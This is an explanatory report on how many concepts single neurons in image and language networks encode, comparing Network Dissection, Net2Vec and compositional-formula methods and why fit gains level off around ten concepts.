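# How many concepts a single neuron encodes, and why longer explanations stop fitting better after about ten

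## Neurons, concepts and how the fit between them is scored

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, that varies with the input. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses what the neurons in the intermediate layers respond to. Researchers find that out afterwards by feeding the trained network many inputs and seeing which ones raise a given neuron's activation.

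Some neurons are easy to name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that a network trained to classify places has a neuron that detects table lamps. Other neurons are harder to name. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an example from Dreyer and colleagues of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that activates strongly for both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers have therefore tried to count how many things one neuron responds to. The published counts differ considerably, partly because the networks differ and partly because researchers count different things under the same name.

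### What a neuron is

A neuron here means one output channel of a network layer, which vision papers also call a "unit" or "filter". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for anything inside a network that yields a single number for an input. Its simplest cases are single neurons and single convolutional channels.

In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in older image networks, a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid laid over the image, so it produces a grid of activations for each image. This grid is much coarser than the image itself. It is 14 by 14 in a late layer of VGG16 and 7 by 7 in a late layer of GoogLeNet, two image classifiers that Fong and Vedaldi studied in *Net2Vec* (2018).

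In a fully connected layer, a neuron takes in the entire output of the previous layer and gives one activation per input, rather than a grid of them. Transformer language models run such a layer once for every token (a word or piece of a word), so each neuron gives one activation per token. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in these models as one coordinate of the vector in the middle of the fully connected block, just after the nonlinear function.

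Mu and Andreas (2020) studied both kinds in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their vision network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes in the Places365 photographs, and they looked at the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. Their language network did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They looked at the 1,024 neurons of its last hidden layer, which is fully connected, so each neuron gives one number per sentence pair.

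### From an activation to a mask

A neuron's activation can take any value in a range. A concept here is a property with a human label that is either true or false of each pixel or input, such as "water" or "the hypothesis contains the word *nobody*". Comparing the two requires converting the activation to on or off. The set of pixels or inputs where the neuron counts as on is its activation mask.

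For vision, Mu and Andreas used Bau and colleagues' rule, which sets each neuron's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all images and positions, lie above it. They enlarge the coarse activation grid to the size of the image by interpolation and then apply the threshold, whereas Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold before enlarging. For language inference, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero as on, because the neurons in that layer output zero whenever their input is negative. Many of these neurons were almost never on, and Mu and Andreas kept only those active on at least 500 of the 10,000 sentence pairs they used.

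The vision rule keeps only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations, so every neuron gets a very small mask of about the same size, whereas under the language rule a mask covers at least 5% of the inputs and may cover most of them. Any comparison between the two networks therefore also compares two ways of drawing the mask. Other cutoffs are possible, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) defines the mask for any chosen range of activations, with the top 0.5% as the common special case.

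### Probing datasets

The concepts come from a probing dataset, a set of labelled inputs used only to test what neurons respond to. It can be unrelated to the network's training data.

The standard labelled dataset for images is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau and colleagues assembled its more than 60,000 images from five existing collections. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 1,197 concepts, which fall into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Most of the rest apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions such as left and right, and left out any label with fewer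 than ten examples. Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from the ADE20k scene collection, which has 1,105 concepts.

For language inference, a new list of concepts was built for the study using 10,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each of the 2,000 most common words and each part of speech has two concepts, one that is true when it appears in the premise and another that is true when it appears in the hypothesis. Four more concepts record how much the vocabulary of the two sentences overlaps. There are over 4,000 concepts in total, nearly all of them about single words.

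A neuron can only be matched to concepts that someone has labelled. Bau and colleagues point out that a neuron will score badly if it responds to something sensible that Broden has no label for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and allow for concepts that a network uses but no human has named, which a probing dataset cannot reveal.

### Intersection over union

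The score that compares an activation mask with a concept is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both the activation mask and the concept) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

A score of 1 means the two match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. Both totals are computed over the whole dataset before dividing, so each pair of neuron and concept gets a single score, not an average of per-image scores.

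La Rosa and Gilpin give a small example with an image of six pixels, a neuron that is on at the first three, and three concepts, here called A, B and C. The last three rows of the table below extend the example to pairs of concepts.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
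| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| A OR C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Concept A shares pixels 1 and 2 with the neuron's mask, and together they cover five pixels, so A alone scores 2/5. Joining A and C by OR counts every pixel that carries either label. This covers all three of the neuron's pixels and adds none outside the mask, because A and C both cover the same stray pixels, 5 and 6. The score rises to 3/5. Joining A to B, the best single concept, gives a lower score than A alone, because B adds none of the neuron's pixels that A lacks and adds a new stray pixel, 4.

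So OR can only add area, and it improves the fit when the new concept adds more area inside the neuron's mask than outside it. AND can only remove area, as the last row shows. AND NOT also can only remove area, because it takes out the overlap with a second concept. A formula built this way to match a neuron's mask is called a compositional explanation, and its length is the number of concepts in it.

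The scores on real networks are low. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept once the IoU passes 0.04, a cut-off that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes as surprisingly low and unexplained. Scores are low partly because a neuron's mask and a concept can cover areas of different sizes. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every pixel of the mask lies on the concept. This is a reason not to expect scores near 1, but it doesn't justify 0.04 in particular. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off on the grounds that moving it changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That supports using it to compare networks, but doesn't help much in working out what a given neuron detects.

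Scores from different papers also may not be directly comparable. Fong and Vedaldi compute the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so firing in other images doesn't lower a neuron's score. For the same mask, the score is therefore at least as high as the IoU over all images.

Finally, IoU measures only how much a neuron's activations overlap with a concept. A high score doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept, or that removing the neuron would change anything. The 2023 critique also makes this point.

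### Three counts with one name

"The number of concepts a neuron encodes" can mean any of three quantities.

One way to count a neuron's concepts is the best-detector count, which assigns each concept in the probing dataset to the neuron in the layer that detects it best, then counts the concepts assigned to each neuron. Fong and Vedaldi used this method. Because each concept is assigned to one neuron, the average over a layer is always the number of concepts divided by the number of neurons, so only the spread around that average is informative.

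Another is formula length, the number of concepts in the neuron's best-fitting compositional explanation. This is the quantity used in Mu and Andreas. The researcher sets a maximum length and looks at how the IoU changes as that maximum increases. Length also includes concepts that the neuron does *not* respond to. For example, one of their neurons has the formula (water OR river) AND NOT blue, which has a length of three and includes "blue" because the neuron stays off for it.

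Another measure is the meaning count, the number of unrelated things that a person, or a language model standing in for one, finds among the inputs that activate the neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) counts meanings for a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B by collecting texts that activate it and grouping them by meaning, which yields several well-separated clusters.

An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a neuron in an image network has a mask that falls on zebras, pedestrian crossings, piano keyboards, striped awnings and bowls of soup. Other neurons in the layer are better at detecting everything on that list except crossings, so this neuron's best-detector count is 1. Its best formula is zebra OR crossing OR keyboard OR awning OR soup, which has a length of 5. A person looking through the images would say the neuron responds to stripes and soup, a count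 of 2. The best-detector count and the formula length can also change while the neuron stays the same. Adding a label for stripes to the dataset could shorten the formula from five concepts to two, and a better crossing detector elsewhere in the layer would reduce the best-detector count to 0.

The term "polysemantic neuron" is based on the count of meanings. Mu and Andreas use it for a neuron that fires for at least some unrelated concepts, following earlier reports of such neurons in vision models, including *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives a common example, a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A long formula doesn't by itself make a neuron polysemantic. Without the soup, our invented neuron would still need four concepts but would have only one meaning. Whether concepts are unrelated is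 also a judgement. One ResNet50 neuron described by Dreyer and colleagues responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, which could count as three meanings, or as two if clocks and combination locks are grouped by their round dials.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, in which changing the activation must also affect how the network handles both concepts. This report uses the looser definition from here on because most of the counting studies never made that check. Barez and colleagues link polysemanticity to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, but they treat this as a hypothesis.

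Mu and Andreas found that in the last convolutional layer of one scene-recognition network, the IoU of the best formula rose as they allowed more concepts, but rose little past ten. In their language-inference network, the scores were still rising past thirty.

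## Counting the concepts each neuron detects best

The best-detector count grew out of Network Dissection, a method that assigns labels in the opposite direction. Bau and colleagues score each neuron in a layer against all 1,197 concepts in Broden and label it with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that score exceeds 0.04. Each neuron therefore gets one label or none. Bau and colleagues note that a neuron may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but they keep only the top label because they wanted to compare whole layers and networks.

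Their published totals therefore count concepts per layer, not concepts per neuron. MIT CSAIL, where the project was based, lists the results for one layer of 256 neurons. Of these, 99 pass the cut-off, and they cover only 61 different concepts because several share a label (at least three are "grid" detectors). The other 157 have no label. This method can't identify a neuron that detects two concepts, even if every neuron in the layer detects ten. Yet Bau and colleagues' examples include a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

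Bau and colleagues also widened the last of the five convolutional layers in AlexNet, an image classifier. Tripling the layer from 256 neurons to 768 increased the number of different concepts that had a detector. Widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, added no significant number of new concepts. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that scene recognition may only need a limited number of concepts.

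### One neuron for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* reverses the assignment, giving each concept the one neuron that matches it best. Their network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects.

The count covered two tasks. The segmentation task used 682 concepts with pixel-level labels and scored each neuron by IoU, computed only over images that contain the concept. The classification task used 1,189 concepts and measured how accurately one neuron's activation predicts whether an image contains the concept. Half of the test images contain the concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

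The main paper reports that about 15% of first-layer neurons won at least 20 concepts in segmentation or 30 in classification, while many neurons won none. The details are in a separate document. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, give the size of each layer, the average number of concepts per neuron, and the neurons with the most wins:

| Layer | Neurons | Segmentation: average wins | Neurons with 20 or more | Classification: average wins | Neurons with 30 or more |
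|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10.7 | 10 | 18.6 | 13 |
| 2 | 192 | 3.6 | 2 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 3 | 384 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |

Ten of 64 is 16%, which matches the main paper. Thirteen of 64 is 20%, so "about 15%" is a little low for classification.

The lists of concepts these neurons detect best are more informative than the totals. One first-layer neuron is the layer's best detector for 30 segmentation concepts. The highest-scoring are leaves, field, leaf, valley, green, grass and vineyard, which strongly suggests that the neuron responds to green. Only the first four of the 30 score above 0.04. At the bottom of the list are labyrinth, cockpit, patio, metal shutters, lockers and terraces, all with a score of 0.0000 on the validation images. The neuron doesn't detect lockers in any useful sense, but every concept is assigned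 to some neuron, even when no neuron in the layer detects it.

Broden's labels generally fit first-layer neurons poorly. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to judge the labels given to neurons that people had found interpretable in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in the first layer and 71% in the last. They accepted 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. Early neurons mostly respond to colours and simple textures, and Broden has few labels for those, so a large share of first-layer wins are probably accidents of this kind.

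The last layer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its top segmentation neuron was the best detector for 22 concepts, starting with videos, bookcase, pantry and magazine, and a person might call it a detector of things in rows on shelves. Only six of the 22 score above 0.04, even though Fong and Vedaldi's version of IoU gives higher scores than Bau and colleagues'.

The classification results are even noisier. One last-layer neuron was the best classifier for more than 100 concepts, including "hospital" with an accuracy of 25% and "indoor badminton court" with an accuracy of zero, both worse than guessing. Fong and Vedaldi warn that many concepts, especially scenes, have only a few examples, so a single neuron can also easily reach 100% accuracy on some of them. The printed lists aren't quite reliable either, since four of the ten last-layer neurons reported as best at classifying 30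 or more concepts have fewer than 30 listed.

### How much of the count is division

The average number of wins per neuron is the number of concepts divided by the number of neurons in the layer. For segmentation, it is 682 ÷ 64 = 10.7 in the first layer and 682 ÷ 256 = 2.7 in the last. This drop doesn't show whether later neurons are more specialised, because it would be the same in a network with random weights.

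The cut-off of 20 wins is therefore about twice the average in the first layer and more than seven times the average in the last. Given that difference, it's unsurprising that ten neurons reach it in the first layer and only one in the last.

In the first layer, a few neurons are the best detectors of far more concepts than chance would predict. If each of the 682 concepts were assigned to a neuron at random, we would expect fewer than one neuron to get 20 or more. The actual number is ten. In the last layer, ten of the 256 neurons are the best detectors of about 450 of the 1,189 classification concepts. Some of this concentration must come from neurons that respond to something broad, such as green, and some from neurons that detect concepts no other neuron does, but the totals alone don't show how much comes from each.

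Mu and Andreas find that lengthening formulas past ten concepts adds little to the fit. They write that this corroborates *Net2Vec*, which they cite for the observation that few neurons detect more than ten unique concepts. They read the figure of ten from a histogram of wins, whereas Fong and Vedaldi themselves report cut-offs of 20 and 30.

The reading is reasonable for segmentation in the last layer. One neuron has 22 wins, which leaves 660 for the rest, enough for at most 60 more neurons to have eleven or more. So at most 61 of the 256 neurons can have more than ten wins, and the true number may be much lower. The reading is doubtful for the first layer, where at least ten of the 64 neurons have 20 wins or more and the average is above ten.

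But the agreement between the two tens is weak evidence, because whether few neurons detect more than ten concepts depends mainly on how many labels and neurons there are. If the 682 concepts were assigned at random within each layer, almost no neuron in the last layer would get more than ten, but about half of those in the first layer would. In Mu and Andreas's own network, with 512 neurons and 1,105 concepts, each neuron would be the best detector of 2.2 concepts on average, whatever the neurons respond to. With ten times as many concepts, the average would be 22.

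### Responding without winning

The histogram also leaves out concepts that a neuron responds to strongly if another neuron detects them better. This is easy to see in Fong and Vedaldi's second list, which contains the 13 last-layer neurons that score above 0.15 for more than one concept on both training and validation images. The table below gives validation scores for the five that respond to animals, with a blank where a concept isn't on the neuron's list.

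| Neuron | Horse | Cow | Sheep | Dog | Cat | Elephant | Concepts above 0.15 | Best of the five for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.178 | 0.158 | | | | 0.305 | 3 | elephant |
| 66 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.213 | | | | 3 | horse, cow, sheep |
| 109 | | | | 0.188 | 0.173 | | 2 | none |
| 130 | | | | 0.153 | 0.256 | | 2 | cat |
| 176 | | | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.169 | | 3 | dog |

Neuron 109 responds to dogs and cats, but neuron 176 scores 0.006 higher on dogs and neuron 130 scores clearly higher on cats. Neuron 109's best-detector count for these animals is therefore zero, and removing the other two neurons from the layer would raise it to two. So the number of concepts a neuron detects best isn't an upper bound on the number it responds to. It isn't a lower bound either, because one neuron counts as the best detector of "lockers" with a score of zero.

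An alternative is to count every concept for which a neuron scores above a fixed cut-off, as in the second-to-last column. This count depends on the cut-off but not on the other neurons in the layer. At the strict cut-off of 0.15, only 13 of the 256 neurons pass for two or more concepts, and the highest count is six. A cut-off of 0.04 would give higher counts.

The count also depends on how finely the dataset divides its concepts. Neuron 111 is counted as detecting four concepts, "screen", "monitor", "tvmonitor" and "silver screen", and neuron 206 as detecting "aqueduct" and "viaduct". The neuron with six concepts responds to dotted, polka-dotted, perforated, studded, honeycombed and chequered textures, which a person could easily describe as one kind of pattern. Fong and Vedaldi suggest something similar for neuron 66, which seems to fire on the torso of a farm animal, and for another neuron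 that fires on round, swirling shapes and so is counted as detecting bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley. They conclude that single neurons may respond to coherent things for which people have no clear label. Neuron 55, which is counted as detecting washing machines and tunnels, is a less clear case. It might respond to a round opening, but that is a guess.

### How many neurons a concept needs

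Fong and Vedaldi also asked how many neurons it takes to detect one concept. They thresholded the activations of all neurons in a layer and learned a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum matched the concept as closely as possible. Then they kept only the neurons with the largest weights, relearned the weights, and measured how the score changed with the number of neurons kept.

According to the main paper, the average segmentation score peaks at 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levels off at about 40 to 50 neurons in every layer, according to the supplement. The weighted combination of neurons beats the best single neuron for most concepts, by as much as 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy.

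A weighted combination of neurons detects the concept "train" better than the best single neuron, number 96. The first image of a train ranks 27th among the images that activate neuron 96 most strongly. When Fong and Vedaldi rank images by the combination instead, most of the top images fit the concept, and even the mistakes (buses and a washing machine) look somewhat like trains.

Fong and Vedaldi plot separate curves for 20 everyday objects, which vary a lot around these averages. Aeroplanes and sofas keep improving as neurons are added. Birds and cows peak at a small number and then get slightly worse, and television monitors get much worse. Bottles and chairs score badly throughout and do best with a single neuron. Extra neurons can't hurt the fit on the training images if the weights are chosen well, since a useless neuron can have a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi say the decline probably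 comes from overfitting, in which the weights fit accidental features of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. They add that the images of bottles and chairs come from more than one source collection.

The same explanation covers many of the concepts for which the combination does worse than one neuron. In segmentation, these concepts either have very few examples or are very small, filling about 1% of the image on average, which makes them hard to learn from a 13 by 13 grid of activations. In classification, most of them have fewer than 100 training examples. The peak of 8 or 16 therefore depends partly on the amount of labelled data. A larger probing dataset could support more weights before overfitting, so the peak could move to a higher number even if the network stayed the same.

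The best-detector count records only one neuron for each concept and leaves out all the others. The peaks give a rough idea of how much this matters. If each of the 682 segmentation concepts used 16 of the last layer's 256 neurons, the average neuron would help detect about 43 concepts, compared with 2.7 by the best-detector count. With 8 neurons per concept, it would help detect about 21. Helping to detect a concept doesn't always mean responding to it, because a neuron can have a negative weight and help by staying off when the concept is present.

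## Fitting longer and longer logical formulas to neurons

Mu and Andreas fit a logical formula to each neuron separately and let the formula grow, whereas Network Dissection limits a neuron to one label and Fong and Vedaldi make neurons compete for concepts. With a maximum formula length of one, Mu and Andreas's method is the same as Network Dissection, so their curve starts from the older method's result.

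### How the search works

Scoring every possible formula would take far too long. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of adding each new one (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts and more than 10³⁴ ways to write one of ten. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas at each step. For a single neuron, the procedure is:

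1. Compute the IoU between the neuron's mask and every single concept, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of those ten with every concept in the list, in each of the three ways. This produces about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Compute the IoU of each new formula and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length, then report the one with the highest IoU.

One example is neuron 483 in the vision network. "Water" scores 0.14 and "river" scores 0.08. Joining them with OR gives 0.15, and excluding blue pixels raises that to 0.16. On its own, "NOT blue" scores only 0.004, because most pixels aren't blue and the mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels. Even a formula that was true of every pixel would score 0.005. But the search ranks whole formulas, so it can still add a concept that scores poorly alone if that concept removes enough pixels outside the mask.

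Keeping ten formulas also means the best single concept can drop out later. The best single concept for neuron 5 is "shelf", with an IoU of 0.033, but its best formula of three concepts is slum OR toilet OR pantry, with an IoU of 0.062.

Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, because it may discard a weak one that would have become the best after another step. La Rosa and Gilpin compared it with a method that guarantees the best formula. Beam search missed that formula for 9% of explanations in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet, 39% in DenseNet and 26% in EfficientViT. These percentages measure only how often it missed the best formula, which may have had only a slightly higher IoU than the one it found.

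### The curve for the vision network

For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, a 68% increase that Mu and Andreas report is statistically significant. They see "diminishing returns after length 10" and use ten as the maximum for the rest of their work on this network. Their plot includes formulas of up to 30 concepts, but they state averages only for one and ten.

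Additional concepts start to improve the fit less well before formulas reach ten. Mu and Andreas list the formulas and scores for the first 40 neurons in the layer, without selecting them. Across 35 of these, the average IoU is 0.055 with one concept, 0.082 with up to three and 0.095 with up to ten. The second and third concepts add about 0.013 each, and the next seven add about 0.002 each. Two thirds of the total gain comes from the second and third concepts, so a researcher could reasonably have said that the plateau (the stretch where further concepts add little) starts at four or five.

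Individual neurons also differ a lot from the average:

| Neuron | What it responds to, by hand inspection | IoU, 1 concept | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | house fronts | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 24 | beds, fireplaces and other things | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 0 | bars and work surfaces | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 7 | fields of plants | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 3 | screens | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
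| 16 | gyms, windmills and other things | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

Adding concepts to the formula for neuron 29 barely improves the fit after the first concept, and the same is true for neuron 0 after the third. For neuron 16, the last seven concepts improve the fit more than the second and third do.

Ten is also only a maximum, so some "length 10" formulas have fewer than ten entries. The one for neuron 30 has six, and the one for neuron 7 has five, counting "vineyard" twice.

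The fit at length ten is still poor. If a formula covered exactly as many pixels as the neuron's mask, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that the overlap was about 18% of each. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that considerable behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest noisy activations, mistakes by the neurons, and concepts for which Broden has no label as possible reasons. The levelling off at 0.099 shows only that this search has run out of useful concepts from this list, so the neuron may also respond to things the formula doesn't include.

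### When ten concepts are one idea

Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas's length-three formula adds "pitch" and "volleyball court", which raises the IoU to 0.12. Their full formula also includes batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, but excludes football fields and railings, and its IoU is 0.17. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

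A person would probably describe most of this ten-concept formula as "sports fields." The dataset, Broden, seems to have no general label for them, so the search combines Broden's labels for specific kinds of sports field.

A longer formula can fit a neuron better but describe it less well, even when the best single concept is right. For neuron 32, which Mu and Andreas describe as responding to red things, the best single concept is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The ten-concept formula scores 0.069 but drops "red". It lists fire stations, bullrings, boxing rings, throne rooms, telephone booths, big tops, rings, joss houses and buses, and excludes grandstands. The neuron may respond only to some kinds of red, or only to large red areas, which would explain why a list of places and objects where those occur matches its mask more closely than "red" does.

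Some concepts in a formula only correct the area covered by others. The ten-entry formula for neuron 3 describes a neuron that responds to screens. Seven entries are auditoriums, two kinds of theatre, silver screens, conference centres, blackboards and lecture rooms. The other three are corrections that exclude ceilings, then floors, then ceilings again. The scene label "auditorium" includes every pixel of the ceiling, where this neuron is apparently inactive, so the search excludes ceilings. Adding "lecture room" later brings in more ceilings, and the search excludes them again.

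To find out how common such cases are, Mu and Andreas took a random sample of 128 neurons and inspected each one by hand, together with its formula of up to ten concepts. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. They divided the 88 into three groups, shown here with three-concept formulas as examples:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share of the 128 | Example |
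|---|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, related names | 50 | 39% | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| One visual idea, unrelated names | 28 | 22% | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

A computer would most easily get the cases in the second row wrong. Cradles, buses and fire escapes are unrelated objects, but Mu and Andreas noticed that the neuron responds to their vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Such a shared visual property is a perceptual abstraction. The neurons in the first row have one too, but there one can also infer it from the names of the concepts.

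By this inspection, the formulas for more than two thirds of the neurons expressed a single idea or a refinement of one, even with up to ten concepts. Reading the plateau as evidence that a neuron encodes about ten concepts would count one idea several times, with sports fields counted as eight concepts and red things as nine.

The 31% depends heavily on what the inspector counts as one idea. An inspector who rejected every perceptual abstraction whose concepts have unrelated names would move all 28 neurons in the second row to the fourth, raising the polysemantic share to 53%. The share could also fall. Mu and Andreas count neuron 21 as polysemantic because it responds to bookcases and fire stations, but its formula also includes garage doors and shelves of videos, and another inspector might see rows of rectangular panels in all of them. They don't report how many people inspected the neurons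 or how often those people agreed. The definition is also broad, since one unrelated concept is enough to make a neuron polysemantic. Neuron 31 counts as polysemantic, although "pool table" alone gives it an IoU of 0.106 and six more concepts raise that only to 0.126.

A neuron's curve is little help in telling whether it is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas label ten of the 35 neurons averaged above as polysemantic. Going from three concepts to ten raises IoU by an average of 0.014 for those ten neurons and 0.013 for the other 25. The sample is small, but if long formulas mainly reflected unrelated meanings, the polysemantic neurons should have gained noticeably more.

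### Whether the second meaning affects the output

Inspecting images can't show whether the network uses both meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Mu and Andreas tested this by crudely editing the input. They studied the last layer before the network classifies the scene, so the connection weights show which neurons contribute most to each answer. One of the main contributors to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

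We would expect this if the igloo activates the neuron and the rest of the network uses that activation as evidence for a clean room. Mu and Andreas also varied the igloo's size and position, and the change was fairly reliable as long as the igloo wasn't too small. It didn't occur in the other scene networks they tried, which is consistent with the error coming from this network's own neurons.

Pasting an object into an image can also exploit a perceptual abstraction. The neuron for vertical rails contributes to the answer "fire escape", and pasting a cradle into a street scene changed the answer to "fire escape", though less reliably than in the igloo test.

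However, an igloo changes the activations of many neurons at once, and the test doesn't hold the others fixed. The result makes it more plausible that the second meaning matters, but it doesn't isolate this neuron as the cause. A reviewer of Mu and Andreas's paper also objected that the examples were tantalising but came without any large-scale measurement. The examples don't show how many of the 40 polysemantic neurons would behave the same way.

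### The curve for the language network

The language-inference network begins with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the premise and the hypothesis separately, word by word in both directions, and turns each into 512 numbers. The two sets of numbers, their product and their difference then pass together through two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons each. Mu and Andreas study the second layer because its neurons respond to the pair of sentences as a whole.

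The curve describes only a small part of that layer, because most of the neurons are active too rarely to be included. Mu and Andreas don't state how many remain, but their counts of repeated formulas imply about 77. The vision curve includes all 512 neurons.

The four overlap concepts mark pairs of sentences whose vocabularies overlap by more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. Besides the labelled concepts, the formulas can use an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with the five words closest to it in a standard table of word meanings. For example, one neuron has the formula NEIGHBORS(couch) OR inside OR home OR indoors OR eating, where every word applies to the hypothesis. This formula has length five but covers nine words, provided none of the neighbours is among the other four. Formula length therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing in the two networks.

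As in the vision network, the scores rise with formula length, but Mu and Andreas report that here they "continue increasing past length 30". The paper gives no averages for this network, so it's hard to say how much the later concepts contribute.

Short formulas already show that many of these neurons follow simple rules about words:

- Neuron 15 is on when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", or contains "sits" when the premise doesn't. Its IoU is 0.239, and it pushes the network towards answering "contradiction".
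- Neuron 870 responds when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and also to a few verbs. Its IoU is 0.123.
- Neuron 99 responds to pairs of sentences that share most of their words, with an IoU of 0.118.
- Neuron 39 responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis, with an IoU of 0.465.

These rules work on the training data because certain words are associated with certain answers in it. "Sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset. The rules also make the network easy to fool. Mu and Andreas took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, but the network answered "contradiction".

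The scores are higher than in the vision network partly because the masks are larger. A formula that is true of every input scores at least 0.05 here, compared with 0.005 in the vision network. It scores much higher for a neuron that is usually on.

The formula for neuron 473 requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most sentence pairs meet these conditions, so the formula can score well only if the neuron is on for a large share of them. It scores 0.586, the highest of the examples in Mu and Andreas's main text, yet they describe the neuron's behaviour as unclear.

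Many of the other formulas also start from a broad condition and then exclude words. Neuron 16, for example, is on when the premise contains a singular noun and the hypothesis doesn't contain "wearing", "sleeping", "sitting" or "eating". Having thousands of words available allows many more exclusions, which may partly explain why the scores keep rising. A formula of 30 concepts could consist mostly of words that keep the neuron off, and few people would say such a neuron encodes 30 concepts.

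Mu and Andreas also compared each neuron's IoU with the accuracy of the whole network on the inputs where that neuron is active. Better-fitting formulas go with higher accuracy in the vision network (correlation 0.31 at length ten) but lower accuracy in the language network (−0.60 at length three). Mu and Andreas's explanation is that the concepts available for the language network are single words, which can't express the reasoning that language inference requires, so a neuron that a few words describe well probably implements a shortcut.

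The vision correlation gets stronger as formulas get longer, while the language correlation is strongest when formulas are short. This suggests that the first few concepts in a language formula often capture the shortcut, and later ones improve the fit without revealing much more about the shortcut. If so, the continued rise past 30 isn't good evidence that language neurons have more meanings than vision neurons.

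### How many neurons share a formula

A reviewer asked Mu and Andreas whether different neurons have similar explanations, and at what length the explanations start to differ. They answered with a count of repeated formulas:

| Maximum length | Vision: formulas found for only one neuron | Language: formulas found for only one neuron | Vision: average neurons per formula | Language: average neurons per formula |
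|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 39% | 2.61 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

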